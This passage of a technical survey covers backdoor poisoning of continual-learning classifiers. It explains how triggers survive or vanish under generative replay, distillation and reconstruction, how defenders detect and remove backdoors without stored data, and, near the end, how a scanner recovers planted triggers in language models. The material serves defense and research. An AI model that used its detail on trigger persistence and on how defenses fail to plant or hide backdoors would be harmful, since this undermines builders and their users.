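While the model trains on this task, it learns to associate the wrong labels with the triggers. Its accuracy on ordinary images stays high, so the builder notices nothing. The generator then reproduces the wrong labels but loses most of the triggers. During the next task, the model trains on zeros labeled "1", mostly without triggers, and becomes worse at recognising ordinary zeros. The attacker doesn't have to alter any input afterwards.

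On handwritten digits split into five tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to around 25%. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 0%, the same as without any replay. With an outlier filter on the replayed digits, accuracy on earlier tasks was still below 50%.

This attacker poisons every task. A single malicious supplier would do less damage, at least if each task has its own generator, but it's hard to say how much less because results at lower poisoning rates are inconsistent. With 5% of each kind of altered sample, accuracy on past digits stayed above 70% in one test but fell to 35% in another, even though the attacker in the second test prepared the attack on a different network from the victim's, which should have made it less effective.

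#### What happens to the trigger

Kang and colleagues also measured how well a generator reproduces triggers. When they put a white square in the corner of some training images, the square appeared in about the same share of generated images. With input-dependent triggers, only 40% of the generated images had a trigger even when 90% of the training images did. When they then trained a new classifier on generated images alone, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for the white square and 0% for the input-dependent trigger.

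A generator loses a trigger only if the trigger depends on the image in a way that is hard to learn. Variation alone is not enough, since triggers made of squares, triangles and circles in random colours and positions survived easily.

If the attack was clean-label and the generator didn't reproduce the trigger, the builder could use the synthetic images as a clean reference set, because their labels are correct. The builder could also generate hundreds of images per class for feature shift tuning, though these would vary less than the same number of photographs. But poison forensics on a synthetic set can't find samples that the generator never reproduced, and the builder can't learn from the set what the trigger looked like.

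If the attack changed labels, losing the trigger also hurts the repair. The builder would fine-tune on mislabeled images, which damages the skills it wants to preserve.

The 25-image trigger of Nguyen and colleagues falls between the two cases because it is the same pattern on every image, like the white square, but faint. Nobody seems to have tested whether a generator preserves it. If a generator reproduced it as often as it appears in the training data, a synthetic reference set would be about as likely as a stored real one to contain triggered images.

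#### What a generator reveals

A generator can memorise individual images and reproduce them almost unchanged, especially if the delivery was small, even though it stores no files. Kang and colleagues cite several attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in a generator's training data, or expose facts about the people in it. A "model only" contract would presumably rule out keeping a generator. Training the generator with differential privacy limits how much it leaks but lowers image quality.

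The builder also shouldn't accept a supplier's ready-made generator in place of the records without checking it. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. The model produces correct-looking pictures that match its prompts, but hides a trigger in those of the target class. Any classifier trained on these pictures gets the backdoor.

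Some studies have removed backdoors from diffusion models using the models' own output. *Elijah* (2023) reports that a backdoor could be removed equally well with 10% of the real data or with the same amount of synthetic data, and *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) also removed backdoors without real data. Those backdoors make the generator produce a chosen image when its input contains a trigger. The repairs were not designed for a generator that reproduces triggers because its training data contained them, which is the more likely problem in generative replay.

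### Images reconstructed from the weights

A builder that may keep only the model can try to recover images from it. *Model inversion* searches for an input $x$ that the model $f$ confidently assigns to a class $y$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \ell\big(f(x), y\big)$$

On its own, this yields something like noise, because many meaningless patterns also get a confident answer. DeepInversion, a widely used method, adds conditions that make the result look more like a photograph:

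$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + R_{\text{image}}(x) + \beta \sum_l \Big( \lVert \mu_l(x) - \bar{\mu}_l \rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x) - \bar{\sigma}_l^2 \rVert_2 \Big)$$

The term $R_{\text{image}}$ penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt jumps between neighboring pixels. The sum compares a batch of reconstructed images with statistics stored in the model. Many image networks have batch normalization layers, which record the average $\bar{\mu}_l$ and variance $\bar{\sigma}_l^2$ of their inputs during training. Reconstructed images should produce a similar average and variance in each layer $l$.

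In continual learning, the builder reconstructs images of the old classes before each update and replays them. The model may then learn to distinguish synthetic images from real ones instead of old classes from new ones. Another problem is that the prompt-based learners Nguyen and colleagues attacked use vision transformers, which normally have a type of normalization that stores no averages, so the most useful term in the formula is missing.

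#### Reconstructions good enough for a repair

In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) examined what reconstructed images need to remove a backdoor. They took a GAN trained on a public dataset of the same kind of object and searched for inputs that make it generate suitable images. These images can look almost perfect, but repairing models with them gave inconsistent results. The average attack success rate after repair was more than ten times the rate after repair with real images.

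They found two causes. Tiny changes to the images were enough to alter the model's prediction, so I-BAU found those changes and trained them away, leaving the real trigger in place. In addition, the model's error on the images was sensitive to small changes in its weights, so fine-tuning on them quickly damaged accuracy. Their method, FRED, adds a term for each problem:

$$\min_z \; L_{\text{prior}}(z) + \lambda_1\, \ell\big(f_\theta(G(z)), y\big) + \lambda_2 \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(G(z)), y\big) \big\rVert_1 - \lambda_4 \cos\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\, f_\theta(G(z) + \delta)\big)$$

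$L_{\text{prior}}$ favors realistic images. The $\lambda_2$ term keeps the gradient small, as it is for data the model has learned well. The last term favors predictions that stay the same under a perturbation $\delta$, which the method repeatedly adjusts to be as disruptive as possible. On a face-recognition model, the two additions raised accuracy after the repair from 70.5% to 83.5% and reduced the ASR from 26.1% to 2.9%.

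The reconstructions didn't contain the trigger. Chen, Zeng and colleagues trained a detector that was 100% accurate on held-out images, and it found no trigger in 100 reconstructed traffic signs per class. It still found none after they pushed the reconstructions toward poisoned versions of the same images. The detection rate remained zero when they poisoned 1% or 2% of the GAN's training images with a nearly invisible trigger. When they poisoned half, it was only 2%.

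That last result seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that a white square appeared in generated images as often as in the training data. The difference is most likely due to the type of trigger, since a solid square is much easier to generate than faint changes across an image. If so, reconstructions should be a reasonably clean reference set against an attacker who hides the trigger well, but less clean against one who uses an obvious trigger.

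FRED relies on the model's error being at a minimum on the data it reconstructs. In continual learning, this holds best right after the model is trained on a task, because later training changes the weights. The builder should therefore reconstruct each task's images from a copy of the model saved at that point. Chen, Zeng and colleagues tested FRED only on models trained once on the full dataset.

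A builder that may keep only one real image per class can use the method to supplement it with reconstructed images. On CIFAR-10 with an input-dependent trigger, repairing the model with one real image per class gave 52% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 18%. Adding 20 reconstructions per class raised accuracy to 85% and cut the ASR to 1%, slightly better than 20 real images (82% and 3%). But the stored image could itself be poisoned.

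Reconstructing training images from a model's weights can create a privacy problem, because the builder then has pictures that resemble the suppliers' data. This is true even though anyone else with access to the weights could extract the same information. In a face-recognition model, each class is a person, so a good reconstruction is a recognisable picture of someone who may have asked for deletion. A builder under a "model only" contract should ask whether it may create such images at all. Using them for one repair and then deleting them would be easier to defend than storing them.

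### Training a replacement model without data

Another approach is to train a second model, the *student*, to imitate the first, the *teacher*, in the hope that the backdoor doesn't come along. This is called knowledge distillation. The student minimises the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities,

$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[ D_{KL}\big(T(x) \,\Vert\, S(x)\big) \big]$$

where $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Data-free* distillation uses synthetic inputs $x$. A generator looks for inputs on which teacher and student disagree most, and the student learns from those.

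*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that data-free distillation can pass a backdoor from teacher to student. The student starts without the backdoor, so the two models disagree strongly about images with the trigger. A generator that searches for disagreement can therefore rediscover the trigger and train the student to respond to it.

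They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 clean, real images, distillation didn't pass on the backdoors. The three methods without original data each passed on between three and eight of them with an ASR above 90%. ZSKT, which uses a generator like the one described above, had an ASR of 96.9% for a grid pattern in the corner. Triggers spread thinly over the whole image mostly failed to transfer, with an ASR of 0% to 17.5% for three of them. The trigger of Nguyen and colleagues is also spread out, so it might also fail to transfer, but they optimised it to survive further training, unlike the triggers in these earlier attacks.

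Hong and colleagues proposed two countermeasures. The first uses a copy of the teacher with the channels in its last layers shuffled. Backdoors rely on a few channels, so the shuffled copy often still gives the same answer for a triggered image, while its answers for ordinary images become erratic. Training avoids inputs whose prediction stays the same after shuffling. The second looks for a disturbance that changes the student's own predictions across many images, and trains the student to ignore it. Shuffling can fail, depending on the random order. Against one trigger resembling a watermark, the ASR was 57.0% with shuffling alone and 22.5% with both measures.

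Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, combined distillation and repair in one procedure. Their student starts as a copy of the backdoored model, so it doesn't have to learn everything again. One generator produces images on which the two models disagree, and a second produces small patches that would change the student's prediction. The student learns to match the teacher on the images and to ignore the patches:

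$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(x) - S(x) \rVert_1 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert S(x) - S(x + p) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is a generated image and $p$ is a generated patch. Repairing a CIFAR-10 model took about six hours on one graphics card.

The table compares the three methods with repairs that used real images. The rows for FRED and for Hong and colleagues are averages calculated from their results for each attack.

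| Method without original data | Attacks | Before, accuracy / ASR | With synthetic data | With real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED, traffic signs | 8 | 97.1 / 99.8 | 93.0 / 7.1 | 96.6 / 4.5 |
| Hong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.8 / 98.7 | 72.3 / 10.3 | 75.5 / 5.5 |
| DHBE, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 95.0 / 87.3 | 94.3 / 1.6 | 90.2 / 2.7 |

The first two rows suggest that real data works somewhat better. FRED makes the fairest comparison because it runs the same repair on real and synthetic images, with 20 real images per class. Synthetic data explains little of the low accuracy in the second row, since real images didn't help much either. The students in that row are smaller than their teachers and learn from scratch.

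DHBE's success warrants more caution. The real-data figure in that row comes from a different repair method, which used 2,000 images and had the lowest ASR of the four methods that Yan and colleagues ran for comparison. DHBE's patch generator also produces patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the same size as the largest trigger in these tests.

The generator might not be able to reproduce a trigger spread over the whole image. Its changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, can add up to at most 5 × 5 × 3 = 75. The limit of 16 steps that Nguyen and colleagues set for their training images allows a total of up to 193 on an image of CIFAR-10's size, and the strength they use for the attack allows up to 578. Yan and colleagues estimate the distance between cats and dogs, the two closest classes in CIFAR-10, at 283. Raising the generator's limit far enough to cover such a trigger could therefore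 teach the student to ignore real differences between classes.

All three methods repair a model after ordinary, one-off training. It is an open question whether they would preserve 200 classes learned over ten tasks, some already partly forgotten.

### Small distilled datasets

*Dataset distillation* compresses a training set $D$ into a much smaller artificial set $A$, sometimes with only one image per class. The aim is that a model trained on $A$ also performs well on $D$:

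$$\min_A \; L\big(\theta_A; D\big) \quad \text{where } \theta_A = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A)$$

During a repair, six distilled images of a class might preserve more of what the model had learned than six photographs, because each distilled image combines information from many photographs. This is a guess, since there is no known test of feature shift tuning with distilled images.

Whether the trigger ends up in the distilled set depends on the attack. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes two. The simpler one adds a trigger to the original data before distillation, as a data supplier would, and distillation may remove it. The other, DOORPING, keeps optimising the trigger during distillation so that it survives. This requires control of the distillation, so DOORPING is a threat mainly when the supplier delivers a distilled set instead of the records. *Rethinking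 Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (2023) also notes that distillation can dilute a poorly designed trigger and that a trigger would be very hard to see in the distilled images. It develops a theory of why certain triggers persist.

A builder that distills a poisoned delivery itself may therefore remove the trigger by luck. But it can't confirm this by looking at the distilled images, and the standard filters won't help much when a class has only a handful of images.

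Researchers disagree about whether distilled data protects privacy. A distilled image usually has no clear connection to any one original, but the formula doesn't limit how much one record can influence the result. Some methods also start from real images and gradually alter them, so the result can still resemble the starting image. If a class has 25 bird photographs, each may considerably influence an artificial image. Before telling a regulator that the set is anonymous, a builder needs to test it or add a formal guarantee.

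### Class prototypes and covariances

The most compact option is to keep only class prototypes, the average feature vectors for each class. Lin and colleagues use them for routing, but a builder can also use them in a repair. If the builder also keeps the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, it can draw artificial feature vectors from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance. Training on these vectors can keep a classifier accurate on old classes, including a new classifier that replaces a suspect one.

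Stored feature statistics are useful only while the part of the model that calculates the features stays the same. If the repair changes that part, the statistics describe features the model no longer produces. A feature vector also isn't an image, so the builder can't put candidate triggers on it or check which prompts it selects. Prototypes can help preserve old skills, but they can't replace images in the search for a trigger.

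*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) shows how stored summaries can help repair a backdoored model. It uses class prototypes to guide changes to the model's features during fine-tuning. But it also needs a small set of clean images and the attacker's target class, and a builder with only statistics has neither.

#### Can the statistics contain the backdoor?

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class carries the trigger, and the trigger moves the average feature vector by $\Delta$. The covariance of the whole class is then

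$$\Sigma = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance in the direction of the trigger. This extra variance is $0.165\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ when 25 of 120 images are poisoned, but only $0.005\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ when 25 of 5,000 are.

A covariance matrix can therefore preserve some evidence of an attack that an average would mostly hide. The spectral signatures method looks for this stretched direction, which the builder could calculate years later from the matrix alone. But the builder couldn't use the matrix to trace the direction back to individual images or rule out a harmless cause, such as a second type of scanner.

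The same term could also interfere with a repair. Artificial features drawn from this distribution would sometimes lie in the trigger's direction and carry the label of the attacker's class, so the new classifier might relearn the link between the two. Both effects follow from the formula, but no one has measured them experimentally in a backdoored continual learner.

#### How private is an average?

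The average feature vector of thousands of scans reveals little about any one patient. But if a class has only one image, the average is that image's feature vector, and an attacker can train a network on public pictures to turn such vectors back into approximate images.

Deletion requests create a less obvious leak. Let $\bar{u}_n$ be the average over $n$ images and $\bar{u}_{n-1}$ the average after one image $x$ has gone. Anyone with both versions can calculate the missing vector exactly:

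$$u(x) = n\,\bar{u}_n - (n - 1)\,\bar{u}_{n-1}$$

If a builder updates its prototype after a patient's deletion request but keeps the old version in a backup, the patient's features can still be calculated by comparing the two versions. Rescaling the averages to a fixed length makes this calculation less direct, but deleting the old version is safer.

Covariance matrices reveal more. A vision transformer commonly produces 768 features, so the matrix has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 different entries. The feature vectors of a class with 120 images contain only 92,160 numbers, so the matrix is about three times the size of the data it summarises. It narrows down what the individual vectors could be without fully determining them, so a builder should not assume that it is anonymous. Keeping only the variance of each feature would need 768 numbers and reveal less, but could lose the trigger's direction.

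### Public data from another source

A builder can also repair the model with data that no supplier provided. A product classifier could use photographs from an open dataset, and the X-ray system could use a public collection of chest scans. The supply contracts don't apply to this data because it contains none of the suppliers' records, but it has its own license and may also be personal data.

How well public data works depends on how similar it is to the original training data. *REFINE* (2025) trains a network that transforms each input before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. It needs only unlabeled images, because the model supplies the labels. Against a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, training with a related dataset, CINIC-10, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 1.40%, but also lowered accuracy from 91.18% to 88.39%. With data like the original, accuracy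 was 89.49% to 91.07% and the ASR was 0.64% to 1.43%, depending on the size of the network.

That is a small loss, but the test was easy because CINIC-10 has the same ten categories as CIFAR-10 and includes the CIFAR-10 images. Unless the researchers removed those images, the "other" data included the original data.

*BDFirewall* (2025) also cleans inputs, but its test was harder because CIFAR-100, which has different categories, replaced CIFAR-10. Over 11 attacks, average accuracy was 5.31% lower and the ASR 1.14% higher than with matching data. The ASR rose most for three attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, the type that Nguyen and colleagues used.

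Repairs that change the model's weights can go much worse. When Chen, Zeng and colleagues ran I-BAU using traffic signs from another dataset, average accuracy over the eight attacks fell to 63%, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still 32%. They had the backdoored model label these public images, and it assigned few or none to some classes, which makes the model forget those classes during the repair. The same images were much more useful for training the GAN in FRED, which could then produce images of every class.

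Even public images without a trigger can transmit a backdoor. One method in the study by Hong and colleagues distills a model using patches cut from a single large photograph. The student had an ASR of 100% with the watermark trigger and 99.6% with the grid. Nobody had put a trigger into the photograph, so the backdoor must have come through the teacher's predictions. Some patches probably happened to resemble the trigger enough to slightly raise the teacher's predicted probability of the target class, and the student learned from that.

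A backdoor can survive distillation even if its trigger is a pattern already common in ordinary pictures. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. The attacker finds a common pattern, relabels the training images that contain it, and later adds it to the images it wants the model to misclassify. Because even clean data contains the pattern, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 96% after distillation on clean images. A supplier of one class would have to send wrong labels to do this. In the X-ray example, however, an attacker could relabel some scans with a common feature as "normal", and distillation would then be unsafe with either real or public scans.

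Public data can also introduce a new backdoor. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, planted triggers in distillation images that a clean teacher already assigned to the attacker's class. The student learned a backdoor that the teacher never had. Anyone can upload images to an open collection, so the builder should screen them as it would a supplier's data. Unlike with suppliers' past data, the builder can keep these images and screen them again when better filters exist.

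## Can a backdoor be found or removed using only the model?

A "model only" contract rules out most of these substitutes for stored data. The builder still has the weights, can run the model on any input, including random noise, and sees the inputs users send later. It can also train the model so that one supplier's contribution can later be removed as a unit.

### Looking for a class with suspiciously high scores

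Neural Cleanse needs clean images because it searches for a pattern that works on all of them. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, proposed a test that starts from random pixels instead. Let $g_c(x)$ be the model's score for class $c$ before it converts scores into probabilities. For each class, the builder searches for the input that beats every other class by the widest margin:

$$r_c = \max_x \Big[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \Big]$$

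The search runs from 30 random images and keeps the best result, which needn't look like anything.

A backdoor should make this margin unusually large for the attacker's class. Real birds differ in species, pose and lighting, but the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, so the model overfits to it. A linear classifier with weight vectors $w_c$ shows the effect. Suppose training gets every sample right by a margin of at least $\tau$. The attacker takes an image $x$ of class $s$, adds a trigger $v$ and changes the label to $t$. The poisoned image and the original then satisfy

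$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x + v) \ge \tau, \qquad (w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau$$

and adding the two gives

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone has at least twice the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary sample.

To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is abnormal, the builder fits a gamma distribution $H_0$ to the margins of the other classes. With $K$ classes in total, it calculates

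$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

and raises an alarm if $p$ is below 0.05.

Wang and colleagues ran the test on 30 CIFAR-10 models for each of ten kinds of attack. It correctly identified the backdoor and its target class in 77% to 100% of the models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged four of 30 clean models. On CIFAR-100, it found at least 90% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. Checking a model took 27 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about eight minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

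The attacks in that comparison changed labels. The $2\tau$ argument doesn't carry over to a clean-label attack, because the attacker's cats already look like cats and training can reach the margin $\tau$ without any help from the trigger. Wang and colleagues also tested an older clean-label attack on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoning rate (%) | ASR (%) | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.27 | 1 of 10 |
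| 1.5 | 65.13 | 6 of 10 |
| 6 | 88.26 | 8 of 10 |
| 25 | 94.13 | 10 of 10 |

These rates must be shares of the target class, since one class is only a tenth of CIFAR-10. The attacker in Nguyen and colleagues' paper altered about 21% of its target class on ImageNet-R, which would put it near the bottom row. But it also optimised its trigger with a loss function that barely falls further once the target class's score is high. This was meant to avoid triggers that also fool clean models, as those made with the usual loss did 34% to 97% of the time. This loss might also make the margin less conspicuous, but nobody seems to have run the test on this attack.

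Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a badly imbalanced training set can cause false alarms. In continual learning, a model that has just trained on 20 new classes and half forgotten the old ones is in a similar state. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check independently had the 13% false-alarm rate seen on CIFAR-10, a builder that tested a clean model after each of ten deliveries would have about a three in four chance of at least one false alarm. The test can't work at all for the X-ray system, which has only two classes, because setting aside the larger margin would leave the builder a single number to fit a distribution to.

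Another option is to run a trigger search like Neural Cleanse on images reconstructed from the model. Wang and colleagues cite two methods that do this. Neither needs clean samples, but both still assume a particular type of trigger, such as a small patch. Neural Cleanse missed the 25-image backdoor even with real images, so there is little reason to expect better results with reconstructed ones.

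### Pruning the most sensitive channels

Each layer of a convolutional network computes many *channels*, each of which responds to some feature of the image. A channel that detects a trigger has to react strongly to a small change in the input. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) looks for such channels using only the model's weights.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, an upper bound is

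$$\lVert F_k^{(l)} \rVert_{\text{Lip}} \le \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the most that the weight matrix $W$ can stretch any vector. All channels in a layer share the product over the earlier layers, so the builder only has to compare their own values $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$. It deletes a channel if

$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu_l + u\, s_l$$

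where $\mu_l$ and $s_l$ are the average and standard deviation of these values in the layer, and $u$ sets how extreme a channel has to be. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The table shows averages over seven attacks on each dataset, in percent.

| Repair | Clean images used | CIFAR-10, accuracy / ASR | Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.03 / 98.72 | 63.43 / 97.47 |
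| Channel pruning | 0 | 93.36 / 2.81 | 62.39 / 1.89 |
| Fine-tuning | 500 or 1,000 | 92.47 / 36.07 | 58.91 / 55.93 |
| Fine-Pruning | 500 or 1,000 | 90.82 / 39.29 | 58.95 / 47.21 |

Zheng and colleagues compared two more methods, NAD and ANP, but on CIFAR-10 the paper reports identical figures for both on three of the seven attacks, probably because of a copying error.

A builder could prune its model routinely, without knowing whether it has a backdoor, and lose about one percentage point of accuracy. Feature shift tuning lowered accuracy by several times as much, although on a different kind of model.

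Choosing $u$ is hard without data. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny-ImageNet, and one network design worked best at about 9. They could measure accuracy and ASR as they lowered the threshold, but a builder with no data can't measure either. They found that values between 3 and 4 work reasonably well across designs. The clean-label attack left the least room for error, and when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, the ASR after pruning was still about 10%.

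The method cannot find backdoors in prompt-based learners. L2P does not change the pretrained network's weights, so they are the same with and without the attack, and nothing calculated from them can reveal a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues tested the method only on convolutional networks, but adapting it to a vision transformer would not solve this problem.

### Cleaning each input before the model sees it

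If the builder can't repair the model, it can try to destroy the trigger. *Input purification* alters every incoming image slightly before classification. Blurring or compression may be enough for a fragile trigger. A stronger version uses a diffusion model trained on public pictures. The builder mixes the image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{a}\, x + \sqrt{1 - a}\, \epsilon$$

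and lets the diffusion model remove the noise again. The diffusion model redraws the fine details from its general knowledge of pictures, so the trigger should disappear while the main object stays. This needs none of the suppliers' data. REFINE and BDFirewall clean inputs too, but they first train a network for the purpose on images like those the classifier will see.

The number $a$ controls how much noise is added, and it is hard to choose. At full strength, the trigger of Nguyen and colleagues changes pixels by up to 48 of 255 steps, and noise strong enough to cover that also covers real detail. A truck would probably still be recognisable, but a small tumour might not be. In the X-ray system, a generator trained mostly on healthy lungs could replace the tumour with healthy tissue, so purification could cause the error that the attacker wants.

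### Watching for prompts that clean images rarely use

In prompt-based learners, a defender can also check which prompts the learner selects, because it keeps selecting prompts for triggered images that it rarely selects for clean ones. In DualPrompt, the selections for clean images are spread fairly evenly across prompts. In DualPrompt with PGP, the prompt that matched triggered images best was the worst match for clean ones.

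Based on this, Nguyen and colleagues propose two defenses, neither of which they tested. The first monitors which prompts the model selects for each input while in use and flags unusual selections. The second follows Fine-Pruning and deletes the prompts that the model hardly ever selects for clean images.

Monitoring has an advantage over filters that inspect a delivery before training, because any trigger in the inputs it checks is at full strength. It needs a record of normal behaviour, which could be as simple as a count for each prompt. If the contract forbids keeping even counts from the suppliers' images, the builder can collect them from users' inputs, most of which are presumably harmless.

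A rarely selected prompt may be harmless, though. It may serve a class that users seldom photograph, and a strict monitor would flag all those images. Deleting the prompt is riskier than flagging images, because the builder has no old images for checking which class the deletion damaged. Deletion may also fail to remove the backdoor, because a triggered image would select the next-best prompts and the classifier would still have the weights it learned from the poisoned images. An attacker who expected monitoring could also optimise the trigger to select popular prompts. CODA-Prompt mixes all its prompts, so there are no selections to count, and the builder would have to monitor the mixture weights instead.

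Both ideas would be cheap to test. A builder could poison a practice model itself and see how many triggered inputs the monitor catches.

### Language models that reveal their own triggers

Language models memorise some of their training text, including poisoned text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that uses this memorisation to look for backdoors. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data or knowledge of what the backdoor does.

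1. The builder gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few simple questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

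In the third step, each candidate $x$ gets a score averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x, p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x, p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x, p) \big]$$

The first term is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in the attention weights of backdoored models. The second is low if the model's next-word predictions become concentrated on unusually few words, and the third is low if its normal answer becomes improbable. The true trigger should have a low total.

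The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six backdoored models. One of the triggers it recovered in that test looked nothing like the real one, but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

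An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a topic, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the topic, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used short texts and one sampling setting, so it is not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, but the scanner's first step would have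 had almost no trigger-related text to use. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they mainly studied fixed triggers and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. They also scanned models straight after poisoning. After training on several more deliveries, a model might no longer reproduce the poisoned text but still respond to the trigger.

Searching without any leaked text seems to be much harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) compared ways of drawing out a planted backdoor when the poisoned data is gone. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, and instead produced strings that break the model's safety training in general. Testing a list of candidate strings and ranking them by attack success recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this requires a list that contains the trigger and some idea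 of the behaviour to look for.

The scanner can also expose private data. The backdoored models reproduced clean examples as well as poisoned ones, though less precisely. If a supplier's data consists of patients' letters or internal emails, the scan could output parts of them. The builder would then hold text it had promised to delete, along with evidence that the model may not be anonymous in the EDPB's sense. The builder should run the scan in a closed environment and then delete the output.

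### Giving each supplier a part that can be removed

All these methods try to separate a backdoor from a model that has already learned it. A builder that trains a separate expert for each supplier can instead delete the whole expert. If the expert was frozen after training, everything it learned from its supplier is still in one place, so deleting it leaves no trace of the backdoor in that expert for further poisoning to revive. Lin and colleagues warn that freezing an expert can make its backdoor persist through all later tasks and become hard to remove, but this applies to repairs that retrain the model.

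This only works if the other experts are independent. In Lin and colleagues' method, existing experts propose new labels for suspicious images in later deliveries. A poisoned expert could therefore influence later experts, and deleting it would not undo that influence. Leaving out the relabeling would avoid this problem. The shared pretrained network must also be clean, because every expert depends on it.

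To find which expert to delete after an incident, the builder can rerun the misclassified input with each expert switched off in turn. If the error disappears when hospital A's expert is off, that expert is the most likely cause. This test requires one misclassified input and no training data.

In class-incremental learning, deletion removes every class that the supplier provided. The attacker also loses its target, since the model can no longer predict that class. A builder with shared prompts can get part of this benefit by removing the target class from the classifier. Triggered images might still be misclassified, but the attacker could no longer choose the class.

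FlexOlmo, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2025, shows that separately owned parts can work in language models at a useful size. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains an expert on its own data, without sharing that data. The experts are then combined in one model, where a router decides which of them process each piece of text. If an owner withdraws, its expert can be removed without retraining the others. Ai2 designed this to give owners control over their data. It is weak against backdoors in one respect, because suppliers train the experts themselves and can use attacks that need control of training, such as the latent attack of Guo and colleagues. Microsoft also warns that attackers can hide ordinary malware in model files, which runs as soon as someone loads them, and recommends conventional malware scanning as the first line of defense.

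### Ten suppliers, one of them malicious

A builder without experts can save a copy of the model after each delivery and return to an earlier one. If the builder knows the trigger, it can search for the last copy without the backdoor by testing the middle copy, then repeating this in the half where the backdoor first appears. With ten deliveries, this takes at most four tests, assuming the backdoor doesn't fade during later deliveries.

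Suppose ten suppliers each deliver 20 of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, and the fourth supplier is malicious. Nguyen and colleagues report training times of 8 to 10 hours for the whole dataset, so training on one delivery takes about an hour. Their learners share prompts between suppliers, but we assume that a system with experts takes about as long.

| Response | Old data needed | Classes lost | Training time |
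|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the fourth expert | None | 20 | None |
| Delete it and buy the classes elsewhere | None | 0 | About 1 hour |
| Return to the copy before the fourth delivery | None | 140 | None |
| Return to that copy and repeat the later deliveries | Suppliers 5 to 10 | 20 | 5 to 6 hours |
| Retrain from the beginning | All suppliers except the fourth | 20 | 7 to 9 hours |

The hours hardly matter at this scale. The options differ mainly in the second and third columns of the table, taken together. Without old data, rollback loses seven times as many classes as deleting an expert. Rollback loses few classes only if the builder discovers the attack soon after the delivery. Experts also have a drawback, because sending an input to the wrong expert usually produces a wrong answer.

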